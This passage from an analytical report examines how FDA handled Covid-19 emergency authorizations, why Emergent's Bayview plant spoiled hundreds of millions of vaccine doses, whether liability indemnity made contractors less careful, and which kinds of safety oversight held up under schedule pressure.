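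On 28 March 2020, FDA authorized emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some patients hospitalized with Covid-19. The authorization relied on small studies, according to Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022). Trump had already promoted the drug, citing a French study of 36 patients that many scientists criticized. Within a month FDA warned about heart rhythm problems, and on 15 June it revoked the authorization because the drug was unlikely to work.

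In August, FDA authorized convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who had recovered. About 100,000 patients had received plasma under a national program, but without a randomized comparison group. The director of the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak. On 22 August, Trump accused FDA of stalling. FDA issued the authorization the next day, one day before the Republican convention.

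Hahn then told reporters that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The 35 percent was a relative reduction in deaths among selected patients who got plasma rich in antibodies, compared with similar patients who got weaker plasma. If 14 in 100 patients die with weak plasma, a 35 percent reduction means that about 9 die with strong plasma, which saves about 5 lives per 100. The comparison did not include patients who got no plasma. Hahn apologized the next day. A large British randomized trial later found no benefit for hospital patients.

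FDA made its antibody test decision with less attention from the White House. From mid-March 2020, it let companies sell these tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior review as long as they checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Well over a hundred products reached the market, many of them inaccurate, and on 4 May FDA began requiring companies to submit their data. In 2021, the head of FDA's device center and a colleague wrote that the original policy had been flawed.

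Political pressure cannot fully explain why these decisions differed from the vaccine decisions, which were under at least as much pressure. The law sets a low bar for emergency use, requiring that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. FDA chose to require stronger evidence for vaccines because millions of healthy people would receive them. A doctor with a dying patient and no proven treatment can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

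FDA announced a numerical standard for vaccines before anyone knew the results. An official who wanted to relax it had to do so publicly, and an outside committee would then discuss the data in an open meeting. FDA had no comparable standard for hydroxychloroquine or plasma and did not convene a committee on either.

The quality of the evidence probably mattered most in whether FDA resisted pressure. In August 2020 it refused a second request to authorize hydroxychloroquine, despite months of pressure from White House adviser Peter Navarro. By then, randomized trials had shown that the drug did not help. That same month FDA gave in and authorized plasma, when no trial could settle whether it worked. FDA staff had also seen the earlier mistakes damage the agency's reputation, which may have made them more determined to resist pressure over the vaccines.

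### Too slow or too fast?

Some critics thought more people died because the FDA waited. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, when more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. Others wanted challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for natural infections. The FDA said it would consider these only if companies could no longer run ordinary trials, and noted that nobody had yet worked out how to run a challenge trial safely for this virus.

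The nine days probably did less harm than the death toll suggests, because administering doses was a tighter limit than supplying them. By the end of December the government had distributed about 12 million doses, but only about 2.8 million people had received one. The two-month rule is harder to assess, because Pfizer might have had enough cases to show efficacy in October. An authorization then would have protected people several weeks earlier, but with much less safety data and, quite possibly, fewer people willing to be vaccinated. GAO's auditor thought the public's doubts came more from the politics around the vaccines than from the speed.

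Critics, including the medical researcher Peter Doshi, objected that the trials mainly counted mild illness. Pfizer's trial recorded only ten severe cases, nine of them in the placebo group. The trials also did not test whether the vaccines stopped people from passing on the virus, though officials later often spoke as if the vaccines did.

After authorization, researchers also lost their best chance to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people over the long term. The FDA had told companies that authorization alone was no reason to end the blinded comparison. But volunteers in the placebo groups wanted the vaccine, and it was hard to justify refusing them, so most had received it within months.

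### What later studies found

The two months of follow-up could not show how long protection would last. Protection against infection fell within months, and new variants reduced it further, while protection against severe illness lasted longer.

The most important side effect of the messenger RNA vaccines was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Among American boys of 16 and 17, about one case was reported for every 9,400 second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Most patients recovered quickly. Even a trial with 20,000 vaccinated boys of that age could have missed the side effect, and Pfizer's trial had fewer than 100. Several studies found higher rates in young men after Moderna's vaccine, which contained more than three times as much RNA per dose. The larger dose may be one reason. If so, some cases resulted from saving time on finding the lowest effective dose.

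In 2024 an international network of researchers published results for 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. The researchers confirmed the link between vaccination and myocarditis, and found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome and blood clots in the brain after AstraZeneca's vaccine. All of these risks were already known or suspected.

U.S. officials have since become more divided. In December 2024 a Republican-led House committee called Warp Speed a great success but accused FDA of rushing the full licence for Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021 to support President Biden's vaccine mandates. In 2025, under new leadership, FDA strengthened the myocarditis warning, ended the emergency authorizations and limited the updated vaccines to older people and those at higher risk. It wanted new randomized trials before approving them for healthy younger adults.

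In November 2025 the new head of FDA's vaccine center, Vinay Prasad, told staff in a memo that the vaccines had killed at least ten children. The memo did not include the medical details other doctors would need to check this claim. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly criticized his plans for stricter vaccine rules. The deaths he described would be too rare for the 2020 trials to have detected, so confirming them would require careful review of individual cases and national records.

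## Why did a Warp Speed factory spoil hundreds of millions of doses?

Between July 2020 and February 2022, workers at a Baltimore factory started enough bulk material for about 700 million doses of two Covid-19 vaccines. About 525 million of those doses went to waste. Clinical trial safeguards could not have prevented this, because a trial tests a vaccine's design, not the factory that later makes it in bulk.

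### A factory kept ready for emergencies

The factory, Bayview, belonged to Emergent BioSolutions, which began in 1998 as a maker of anthrax vaccine, mainly for the US military. In 2012 the health department chose Bayview as one of its preparedness centers, plants it could call on in a pandemic. Emergent installed disposable equipment there so that staff could switch between products. According to the company's reply to FDA inspectors, *Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021), over the next eight years staff worked on an experimental flu vaccine, on government orders connected with Ebola and Zika, and on products still in clinical trials. They had never run the plant at full capacity.

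In May 2020 the department placed a $628 million order under the 2012 contract, which was quicker than holding a new competition. The price later rose to about $651 million. Of that, $542 million reserved space at Bayview and two other Emergent plants, at about $27 million a month, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca then signed their own contracts with Emergent, for $482 million and $174 million.

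Emergent had been negotiating with another vaccine maker, but the government directed it to give the space to AstraZeneca. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines both went straight to full-scale production because the need was so urgent. Emergent did not say who made that decision. In March 2021, Bayview was AstraZeneca's only American source of bulk vaccine and Johnson & Johnson's only active one, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

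### How one vaccine gets into another

Both vaccines are viruses that carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells. Their designers removed genes that the viruses need to multiply, so the vaccines can't spread inside a person. To multiply them, a factory grows them in tanks of living cells that supply what is missing.

This makes cross-contamination, the transfer of one product into another, much more dangerous than a speck of dirt. Suppose one stray virus particle gets into the wrong tank and infects a cell, which releases 1,000 new particles (an illustrative number). After three rounds of infection, there could be a billion. The cells eventually run out, but a trace too small to see can still ruin a batch.

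To prevent this, a plant must keep the two viruses apart at every step. Each vaccine gets its own rooms and air supply, usually with pressure differences that stop air drifting between areas. Workers shower and change before moving from one area to the other. Staff sterilize waste with steam before it leaves and disinfect containers of raw materials on the way in.

Bayview made the vaccines in separate areas, but waste from AstraZeneca's area left through a warehouse where staff stored and weighed ingredients for Johnson & Johnson's. FDA inspectors who later watched security footage saw workers dragging unsealed bags of medical waste across the warehouse floor and bumping them against containers of ingredients, according to findings in exhibits published by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Workers also squashed the bags by hand and took off protective gowns beside the ingredients.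 One worker entered both production areas on each of 19 days in about a month, and the shower log recorded one shower.

Some of this was carelessness, but the building was also too small for the work. The inspectors found that Bayview could not sterilize its waste quickly enough, and that nobody had checked whether it could before bringing in one of the vaccines.

### Who knew the plant was not ready

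Almost everyone with a stake in Bayview inspected it in 2020, and nearly all of them found similar faults. FDA's rules for running such a plant, known as current good manufacturing practice, cover cleaning, training, records and much else. The subcommittee's two reports on Emergent record these warnings:

| 2020 | Who looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| April | BARDA, the health department agency that awarded the contract | "Substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking the rules |
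| April | FDA | Poor training, and poor separation of areas to prevent mix-ups |
| June | Johnson & Johnson | Mold, and a "deficient" strategy against virus contamination |
| June | AstraZeneca | Weak contamination control and faulty cleaning |
| June | Warp Speed's manufacturing adviser | Too few staff, who needed extensive training |
| June–July | BARDA again | Three critical problems, including control of microbes |
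| September | FDA again | Plant still not following the rules |
| October | Johnson & Johnson again | Mold, damaged floors, overcrowded equipment |
| November | Emergent's outside consultant | "A direct regulatory risk" |

The FDA's April 2020 inspection had much less to do with what eventually went wrong than the June audits did. Fierce Pharma's *Emergent's Baltimore plant flagged for quality control concerns last April* (2021) explains that the inspectors were looking at the plant's contract testing laboratory. Their warning about mix-ups concerned areas for holding rejected material, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Inspectors Cited Critical Problems at Emergent Facility*. Neither Covid-19 vaccine was in production yet.

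Emergent's managers privately agreed with the auditors. Sean Kirk, the head of manufacturing, wrote that June that it was "a huge understatement" to say the quality group had room to improve, and that he had warned senior executives for years. A month later he told AstraZeneca he was confident in Bayview's quality systems. These emails appear in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. In February 2021 Emergent's board gave Kirk a bonus of about $320,000 and another $100,000 for "exceptional performance".

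A company needs FDA's permission to release vaccine, but not to make it at risk. FDA told Emergent in June 2020 that the plant was not ready for commercial work, and gave the company recommendations in September. FDA's Peter Marks later told the subcommittee "Shame on us" for thinking that Emergent's manufacturing experience meant it would make good vaccine. The two vaccine companies could have refused to start, but they accepted Emergent's plans to repair the plant while it was running. Johnson & Johnson's executives went ahead in November even though their compliance director had warned them about the risks.

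The argument for using Bayview was reasonable. Few plants could grow live viruses on this scale, thousands of people were dying every day, and a plant that lost half its batches could still supply a very large number of doses. The argument was weaker for growing two viruses there at full scale before the staff had learned to grow one.

Robert Kadlec, whose office awarded the contract, later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that nobody had informed him of the inspections. He said the findings were "kind of a big deal". Kadlec had been a paid consultant to Emergent from 2012 to 2015. The subcommittee questioned this connection but did not show that it influenced the award.

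### The batch that failed its test

Emergent made the contaminated batch between 19 January and 21 February 2021 and sent samples to Johnson & Johnson for testing. On 5 March one result fell outside the specification. Technicians then examined control cells, which a plant grows alongside the vaccine without adding any virus, and found AstraZeneca's virus in them.

Emergent notified AstraZeneca and the health department on 26 March, three weeks after the first bad result. Newspapers reported on 31 March that the batch would have made up to 15 million doses. The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant on 3 April and ended AstraZeneca's production there on 11 April. The FDA began its inspection on 12 April and asked Emergent to stop all new production on 16 April.

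Emergent concluded that the ingredients for the batch had probably picked up the virus from AstraZeneca's waste. FDA called this investigation incomplete. Emergent's investigators had not considered one worker as a possible source, although he had entered both production areas on 4 February and weighed ingredients for the suspect batch the same day. The footage does not establish which route the virus took, because several were possible at the time.

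Emergent said that the bad batch had never left its control and that tests of all its other batches found no viral contamination. It had hired a former head of quality operations at Pfizer in November 2020, and it promised repairs, retraining and outside checks. Its chief executive apologized at a House hearing in May 2021.

The subcommittee later found evidence that Emergent had also hidden a possible quality problem from the FDA. On 11 February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed yellow "hold" tags from two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine that had a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant working for Emergent wrote that, as he understood it, the tags were removed "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. An Emergent spokesman said the company had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF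 Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. Johnson & Johnson was alarmed enough to end its agreement with Emergent a few weeks after the subcommittee published its findings.

### Why the bad batch never reached patients

Two checks were supposed to protect the vaccine. The first, keeping the plant fit to produce, failed for most of a year while people kept reporting the failure. The second was batch release, in which staff test samples from each batch and review its production records before approving it for use. That check caught the contaminated batch before it went into vials.

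It helped that Johnson & Johnson had its own interest at stake, because its name would be on the vaccine. Nobody seems to have tried to overrule this test result, whereas at Lockland the customer's managers had overruled the inspectors who rejected parts.

FDA was a further barrier. In April 2021, Janet Woodcock stated in *FDA Continues Important Steps to Ensure Quality* that the agency had not authorized the Bayview plant and that no vaccine made there had been used in the United States. FDA then reviewed the existing batches one by one. In June it announced that it was releasing two and rejecting several others, but still refusing to authorize the plant. It also required that regulators in any country importing the vaccine be able to learn how Emergent had made it.

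Batch testing does not make up for a bad plant, though, so regulators inspect factories as well as vials. Suppose a test misses one contaminated batch in 100 and never rejects a good one. If 2 percent of one plant's batches are contaminated, about one in 5,000 of the batches that pass will be bad. At a second plant, where half the batches are contaminated, about one in 100 of those that pass will be bad. Patients who receive doses from the second plant face about fifty times the risk, even though the test is equally good at both.

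### Counting the lost doses

Before a House subcommittee investigated, Emergent and officials had disclosed the loss of about 85 million doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. In May 2022 the subcommittee raised the figure to nearly 400 million, and in August it added another 135 million.

| What happened to the material | Doses (millions) |
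|---|---|
| Made before the April 2021 pause and destroyed for poor quality | 240 |
| Made before the pause and expired in quarantine (AstraZeneca) | 60 |
| Made before the pause and released by FDA | 180 |
| Made after the restart and rejected by May 2022 | 90 |
| Made after the restart and rejected by August 2022 | 135 |

These are the doses that the bulk material would have yielded, not filled vials, and some of that material came from batches that workers abandoned partway through. The 60 million expired doses may have had nothing wrong with them. The cross-contaminated batch got most of the publicity but accounts for only about 3 percent of the total, so giving each vaccine its own building would have saved only a small part of what Bayview lost. Microbes spoiled several times as much material as cross-contamination did, and AstraZeneca's specialists partly blamed poor cleaning for the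 persistent microbes in its batches.

The restart went worse than the original run. Production resumed in August 2021, after two more FDA inspections had found problems, and none of the 225 million doses started after the restart was used. In early 2022, regulators from Canada, South Africa and the European Union all found the plant was breaking their rules when they inspected it. The European inspectors concluded that contamination was still "not under control".

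The 300 million doses lost from the first run could have vaccinated nearly 250 million people, since Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed one dose and AstraZeneca's two. That is an upper limit, because the doses still needed bottling, shipping and injecting. Americans lost relatively little, since they had Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines and had received 147.8 million doses by late March 2021. The harm fell mainly on countries still waiting for supplies. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021) said the failure had delayed vaccination for millions of people around the world, which seems very likely. The later losses probably mattered less, because by early 2022 Johnson & Johnson was reassessing whether it needed the plant's output.

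### More money than trained people

In the summer of 2020, Emergent reported to the health department that most of its temporary employees had "little or no pharmaceutical experience". The people who should have supervised them kept leaving. Bayview's senior quality director was replaced twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and a Johnson & Johnson representative said the turnover made it hard to build a relationship with whoever held the post.

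Other vaccine plants also had trouble staffing quality control. GAO reported that 16 Defense Department personnel, requested by Warp Speed officials, were still serving as quality control staff at two unnamed vaccine plants in January 2021. Managers at one facility told GAO they had struggled to fill middle and senior posts, including those responsible for safety and quality.

The program had billions of dollars to spend, yet officials had to borrow even sixteen people from the military, which suggests that money alone could not supply them. By December 2020 the government had also put priority ratings on 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts, but no similar measure can quickly provide an experienced microbiologist, because the training takes years and the good ones already have jobs, often at other vaccine plants.

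The shortage affected the government too. When the health department took over the program from the partnership at the end of 2021, GAO found that the health department had no strategy for replacing the Defense Department's specialists. The health department disagreed with GAO's recommendation but later made its temporary staff permanent.

### What the contracts required

A quality clause in Emergent's contract required the company to keep the reserved space ready to operate under good manufacturing practice and to report monthly on anything that affected its availability. But the government owed the monthly fee even if Emergent made nothing. Emergent's finance chief told investors in July 2020 that reserving the space involved minimal costs, so most of the fee was profit. AstraZeneca also paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed or were never finished.

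The health department could have used the quality clause in July 2020, when BARDA reported the three critical problems at the plant. Instead it added $30 million to reserve more space. It withheld money only after the contamination in March 2021, and ended the contract that November, having paid $330 million. It chose not to terminate for default because it wanted to avoid a long legal fight. If the department had paid part of the fee only after the plant passed BARDA's audit, Emergent would have had a strong reason to fix the faults before production began.

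Much of the other pandemic spending went through "other transaction agreements," which are exempt from some federal contract laws and let an agency write its own terms. By March 2021 three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion this way, mainly because it was fast, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). The Defense Department awarded $7.2 billion of that to members of industry consortia, which private management firms help run. These firms' work can be closely tied to government decisions, such as who receives a contract, so federal guidance calls for extra oversight of them. GAO found that two agencies' policies did not mention this extra oversight.

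Those gaps deserve attention, but they do not explain the spoiled doses at Bayview. Emergent had a conventional contract with a clear quality requirement, and before the first commercial batch, officials had audits showing that the company was not meeting it.

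## Did protecting firms from liability make them less careful?

Emergent had little reason to fear lawsuits from patients over the vaccine it made at Bayview, because a 2005 law protects makers of emergency vaccines from nearly all such suits. Critics of these laws worry that a company takes less care when someone else pays for the harm it causes, a problem called moral hazard. Two earlier cases don't fit that pattern. DuPont was unusually careful at Hanford even though it had very broad protection, and Cutter, which had no protection, sold vaccine that paralysed children in 1955.

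### Why firms ask for protection

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how likely an accident is and how much it would cost, but nobody could estimate either at Hanford. The Isegoria blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025) quotes General Groves explaining that nobody knew how likely the hazards were, when their effects might appear or how bad a major accident could be. Secrecy was another obstacle because insurers share large risks with other insurers, all of whom would have had to learn about the plant.

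DuPont had not chosen the schedule either. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces the company and government's record of how the contract came about. DuPont's staff spent three days reviewing the research in Chicago, found "no apparent fatal obstacles" and stressed that they had no experience in the field. The government insisted on going straight to production, although engineers lacked important information they would normally need. The government demanded that pace, so it was reasonable to ask it to carry the extra risk.

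Companies that expect the government to cover their liability can lose a lot of money if their contracts don't promise it. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military ordered for use in Vietnam, paid $180 million in 1984 to settle veterans' claims. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996 because their contracts contained no promise of reimbursement.

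Vaccine makers had a different reason for concern, which began with a lawsuit against Cutter by the families of two children who had caught polio after receiving its vaccine. In January 1958 a California jury found that the company had not been negligent. But the judge had told the jurors that a seller also gives an implied warranty, an unwritten guarantee that a product is fit for its purpose. The jury found that Cutter had breached this warranty because its vaccine had given the children polio, and it awarded the families $147,300.

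Cutter appealed, arguing that the guarantee protected only direct buyers and that the families had not bought the vaccine from Cutter. California courts had already made an exception for food, and in 1960 an appeals court extended it to vaccines. Cutter paid about $3 million in all to settle the claims.

Liability without negligence gives a company a reason to look for dangers that regulations don't cover. But a company can also follow every rule and still lose in court, so some makers will raise prices or leave the market. Later courts were more lenient about the unavoidable risks of properly made vaccines, but strict about warnings. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 verdict against Wyeth over a baby who developed polio after an oral vaccine. Nobody had warned the baby's parents of the risk, although Wyeth had warned the clinic.

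On 5 January 1976, before anyone knew of the outbreak at Fort Dix, a federal health official warned that liability could drive vaccine makers out of business, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology. That summer, insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine. A mysterious pneumonia among veterans in Philadelphia, later named Legionnaires' disease, raised fears that swine flu had arrived. Soon afterward, in August, Congress passed a law to protect the vaccine's makers.

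### Five ways to move the cost

| Arrangement | Who is protected | Misconduct excepted | Who pays the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's wartime contracts | DuPont | Bad faith or lack of normal care by senior managers (1940 contract) | The government |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Anyone liable for a nuclear accident | None that reduces victims' payments | Insurers, then all reactor owners; the government for its own contractors |
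| Public Law 85-804, 1958 | Defense contractors, for unusual hazards named in the contract | Bad faith or willful misconduct by senior officials, but only for some losses | The contractor, which the government reimburses |
| Swine flu law, 1976 | Vaccine makers, distributors and unpaid vaccinators | Negligence, for which the government could recover its costs | The government |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Makers, distributors, officials and vaccinators | Willful misconduct causing death or serious injury | A federal compensation program |

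DuPont took a fee of one dollar for Hanford. *The Manhattan Project* links this to the company's public image, since people had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. The government accepted responsibility for all damage. It also set up a fund for ordinary claims, which DuPont held so that money would still be available many years later. In 1950 the company agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

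DuPont's 1940 contract for a munitions plant it ran in Morgantown, West Virginia, included such a promise. It covered loss or damage "of any kind whatsoever" unless the company's officers or the plant's top managers personally failed to act in good faith or with their usual care (quoted in Turner, 2002, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. versus United States of America*). DuPont would have kept its protection even if a foreman had been careless. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) notes that clauses this broad were apparently not unusual then, and that a company might well have refused the work without one.

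DuPont had trouble collecting on the government's promise. It spent $1.3 million investigating pollution at Morgantown under an environmental law passed in 1980, and the government refused to reimburse it. By then neither side could find the 1946 agreement that had ended the contract. The trial judge ruled that officials had no power to make an open-ended promise to spend public money, and DuPont won only on appeal in 2004.

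People living near Hanford waited even longer. Thousands began suing the plant's contractors in the early 1990s over radioactive iodine, and the government paid the companies' legal costs. In 2005 a jury awarded about $500,000 to two of the six plaintiffs in test cases. The last claims were settled in 2015, about seventy years after the largest releases. Congress had created a separate program for sick nuclear weapons workers in 2000.

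Price-Anderson treats commercial reactors differently from government plants. A commercial operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country contributes, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each owner has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Act did not cover the owner's cleanup, which cost about $1 billion.

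The standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2023) normally does not require a contractor running an Energy Department plant to buy insurance. The government pays even if the contractor was grossly negligent. In 1988 Congress considered removing that protection but instead let the department fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. This is a sensible compromise because victims still get paid and contractors still have a financial reason to be careful.

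Public Law 85-804 made permanent the wartime contracting powers that Roosevelt had delegated in 1941. Injured people can still sue the contractor, and the government covers what insurance does not. If the company's leaders commit willful misconduct, the company loses protection only for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government. In 1998 the Army used the law to cover anthrax vaccine from the company that became Emergent. Little public evidence shows how well injured people have done under the law.

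### What the injured received

The 1976 law made the government the only defendant in swine flu vaccine cases. It also required a consent procedure that told people about their legal rights, according to U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976). GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* reports that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600 altogether. It also reports that the manufacturers had $230 million of liability insurance, which they counted as a production cost.

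That audit came too early to judge the program. In June 1978, officials had announced that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would need to show only that the vaccine had caused it, not that anyone had been negligent. Later accounts put the final payments at around $90 million on about 4,000 claims. Many people still had to go to court to prove that they had the syndrome or that the vaccine had caused it.

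The PREP Act mostly keeps people out of court. Someone injured by a Covid-19 product must apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program within a year of receiving it. The program has no judges and doesn't pay for lawyers, and the department that runs it also reviews any request to reconsider. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the results up to 1 June 2026:

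| Covid-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 2,944 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,633 |
| Denied: injury or cause not proved | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 |

About 1.5 percent of decided claims were eligible. But three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or missed deadlines, so they are little evidence of whether the vaccines had injured the claimants. Of the claims reviewers judged on the medical evidence, 109 succeeded and 1,457 failed, a success rate of 7 percent.

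The 60 payments totalled about $7.4 million, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), a private newsletter. Most of that was a single payment of $5.9 million for blood clots after a Covid-19 vaccine, listed in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (KFF, 2026), a brief by a health policy organisation. The brief also reports that about three-quarters of the program's payments for all products were under $10,000.

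Routine vaccines have a more generous compensation system. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits led some makers of childhood vaccines to leave the market and others to raise prices. A tax on each dose funds it, specialist judges hear the cases, and claimants usually get their legal fees even if they lose. It has found half of its 26,670 decided petitions eligible and paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair, because many recent awards were for shoulder injuries from the injection, which are easy to recognise. The program also has an official table of injuries it presumes a vaccine caused. Covid-19 products had no such table when AMGA's *Immunizations Brief* (2026) reported in July that the health department planned to propose one.

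### Testing the moral-hazard argument

Suppose a company can spend $2 million on better cleaning, which cuts the chance of a disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the disaster would do $500 million of harm, the cleaning prevents 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, of expected harm. The company breaks even if it expects to bear a fifth of the harm, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or a wrecked factory. It will therefore buy the cleaning if it has to pay for all the harm, but not if it has full indemnity and nothing else to lose.

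Liability does least to prevent disasters whose damages would far exceed what a company is worth. In the same calculation, a company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so the cleaning saves it only $1 million on average and isn't worth buying, even without any indemnity.

The indemnity did not make DuPont careless about reactor accidents. The 1943 memorandum states that cooling water would begin to boil within three seconds if the flow stopped, that burning uranium could spread a deadly radioactive cloud, and that "No precautions will guarantee safety". DuPont had its reputation and its own employees to protect, and with a one-dollar fee it could not profit from neglecting safety. The indemnity may have made the company more candid, since a firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason not to write down how one could happen. In 1947, fear of a lawsuit helped persuade an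 Atomic Energy Commission official to keep the plutonium injections secret.

DuPont's treatment of Hanford's neighbors is less reassuring. The company took great care to guard against sudden accidents, but the plant also released iodine that people couldn't see and whose effects would take years to appear. Ignorance explains some of this, because the memorandum names xenon as the main known radioactive gas from the chemical process. The military's hurry probably explains more. But an uninsured company might have worried about lawsuits over this kind of harm, so moral hazard may also have contributed.

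Emergent's contracts probably did more to make it less careful than the PREP Act's liability protection did, because Emergent got paid whether or not its Bayview plant made usable vaccine. The PREP Act covers injuries from a product's use, and Bayview's contaminated batch never reached a patient, so Emergent would have had almost nothing to pay for injuries even without the law. Johnson & Johnson had the same immunity and still rejected the batch. The PREP Act also didn't protect Emergent from its own investors, who accused it of misleading them about the plant. Emergent settled their lawsuit for $40 million in 2024.

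Far more cases of paralysis followed Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955 than any competitor's, but liability can't explain the difference because all the makers were equally open to lawsuits. Liability also couldn't make Cutter guard against a danger that its tests failed to reveal. The jury's finding that Cutter was not negligent is open to argument, since other firms did much better under the same government requirements. But if Cutter was negligent, the threat of lawsuits did not prevent it.

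These cases suggest that indemnity has little effect on how careful a company is when the company has something else to lose, such as a valuable brand or payment that depends on passing inspection. The cases are too few and too different to show that indemnity has no effect at all. Showing that would require comparing similar companies doing similar work with and without protection.

Criminal law may also deter carelessness, because an indemnity cannot protect anyone from prison. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1975 that, under American drug law, a manager can be guilty of a minor offense for a violation in their area of responsibility, even without knowing about it. But prosecutors rarely use that power, and the wartime cases against Anaconda and Carnegie-Illinois ended in small fines or acquittal. Customers can also prevent harm by inspecting the product themselves, provided they are willing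 to reject it, as Johnson & Johnson was and the Army at Lockland was not.

Liability has a much clearer effect on whether companies take part than on how careful they are. Insurers' refusal to cover manufacturers held up the swine flu program, and lawsuits drove some makers of childhood vaccines out of the market. A government that needs a dangerous product quickly will usually have to offer protection. It can still compensate injured people, as the system for routine vaccines does, and fine a careless contractor or withhold its fee.

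## Which kinds of oversight survived the pressure, and why?

Indemnity explains little about why some crash programs kept their safety checks and others let them lapse, so the table compares the checks themselves. It shows whether the people running each check kept the power to stop work or publish, and whether they used it despite pressure to stay on schedule.

| Check | Reported to | Power to stop work | Used against the schedule? | Outcome |
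|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army inspectors at Lockland, 1941–43 | Army officers who needed the engines | Could reject parts, but Wright could appeal | Yes, and superiors overruled them | Eroded until the Senate stepped in |
| Truman Committee, 1941–48 | The Senate | None, but could publish | Yes | Survived |
| Ship fracture inquiry, 1943–46 | The Navy secretary | None, but members' agencies could issue orders | Yes, over welding plans | Survived |
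| Manhattan Project health staff, 1942–46 | Managers building the bomb | Could advise and set limits | No clear case | Unclear |
| Polio vaccine licensing, 1955 | Public Health Service | Could refuse a licence or ask for a recall | Only after children fell ill | Failed, then recovered |
| Vaccine trial monitoring boards, 2020–21 | Trial sponsors and federal officials | Could recommend stopping a trial | Yes, one board disputed AstraZeneca's figures | Survived |
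| FDA's two-month follow-up rule, 2020 | FDA's commissioner, under the White House | Could refuse authorization | Yes | Survived |
| Audits of the Bayview plant, 2020 | Vaccine companies, health department, FDA | Customers could withhold work or money | No | Eroded |
| SEMATECH audits, 1988–96 | Congress and the Defense Department | None, but DARPA could withhold money | No clear case | Tracked the money, not workers' health |

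Four of the nine oversight arrangements clearly survived the pressure, and two eroded. The Manhattan doctors and the SEMATECH auditors are hard to judge because the record contains no case in which their work openly conflicted with the schedule.

### Five explanations

The common advice that inspectors should report to someone who isn't responsible for output fits Lockland, where the inspectors' superiors needed engines, and the Truman Committee, whose members did not. The best counterexample is the ship inquiry, where two of the four members were reviewing their own organisations yet criticised the shipyards in print. Their rank probably explains this, since no shipyard manager could transfer the head of the Navy's Bureau of Ships. Independence wasn't enough in 1955, when the Public Health Service, which sold no vaccine, licensed Salk's despite Bernice Eddy's warning.

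Officials may also find it easier to resist pressure if they publish a rule before anyone knows the results. FDA did this for Covid-19 vaccines and resisted the pressure, but it gave in on plasma, for which it had no such standard. The polio vaccine is evidence against this explanation, because the government had issued its requirements a year before the trial results, and the required tests missed live virus. A rule set in advance can protect officials from pressure, but it doesn't make up for what they don't know when they write it. Someone also has to enforce the rule. Emergent's contract required good manufacturing practice, but the health department kept paying after its own auditors found that the plant fell short.

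Stopping one supplier is easier when others can carry on. AstraZeneca's long American pause did not hold up Pfizer or Moderna. But Bayview was the only active American source of bulk material for two vaccines, which made its customers more willing to accept promises of repair. Having several suppliers helps only if they don't share the fault. The country had many shipyards, but closing one would have achieved little because the others were welding similar ships from similar steel. The polio vaccine makers all used Salk's process, and in May 1955 the surgeon general paused every firm's vaccine, not just Cutter's.

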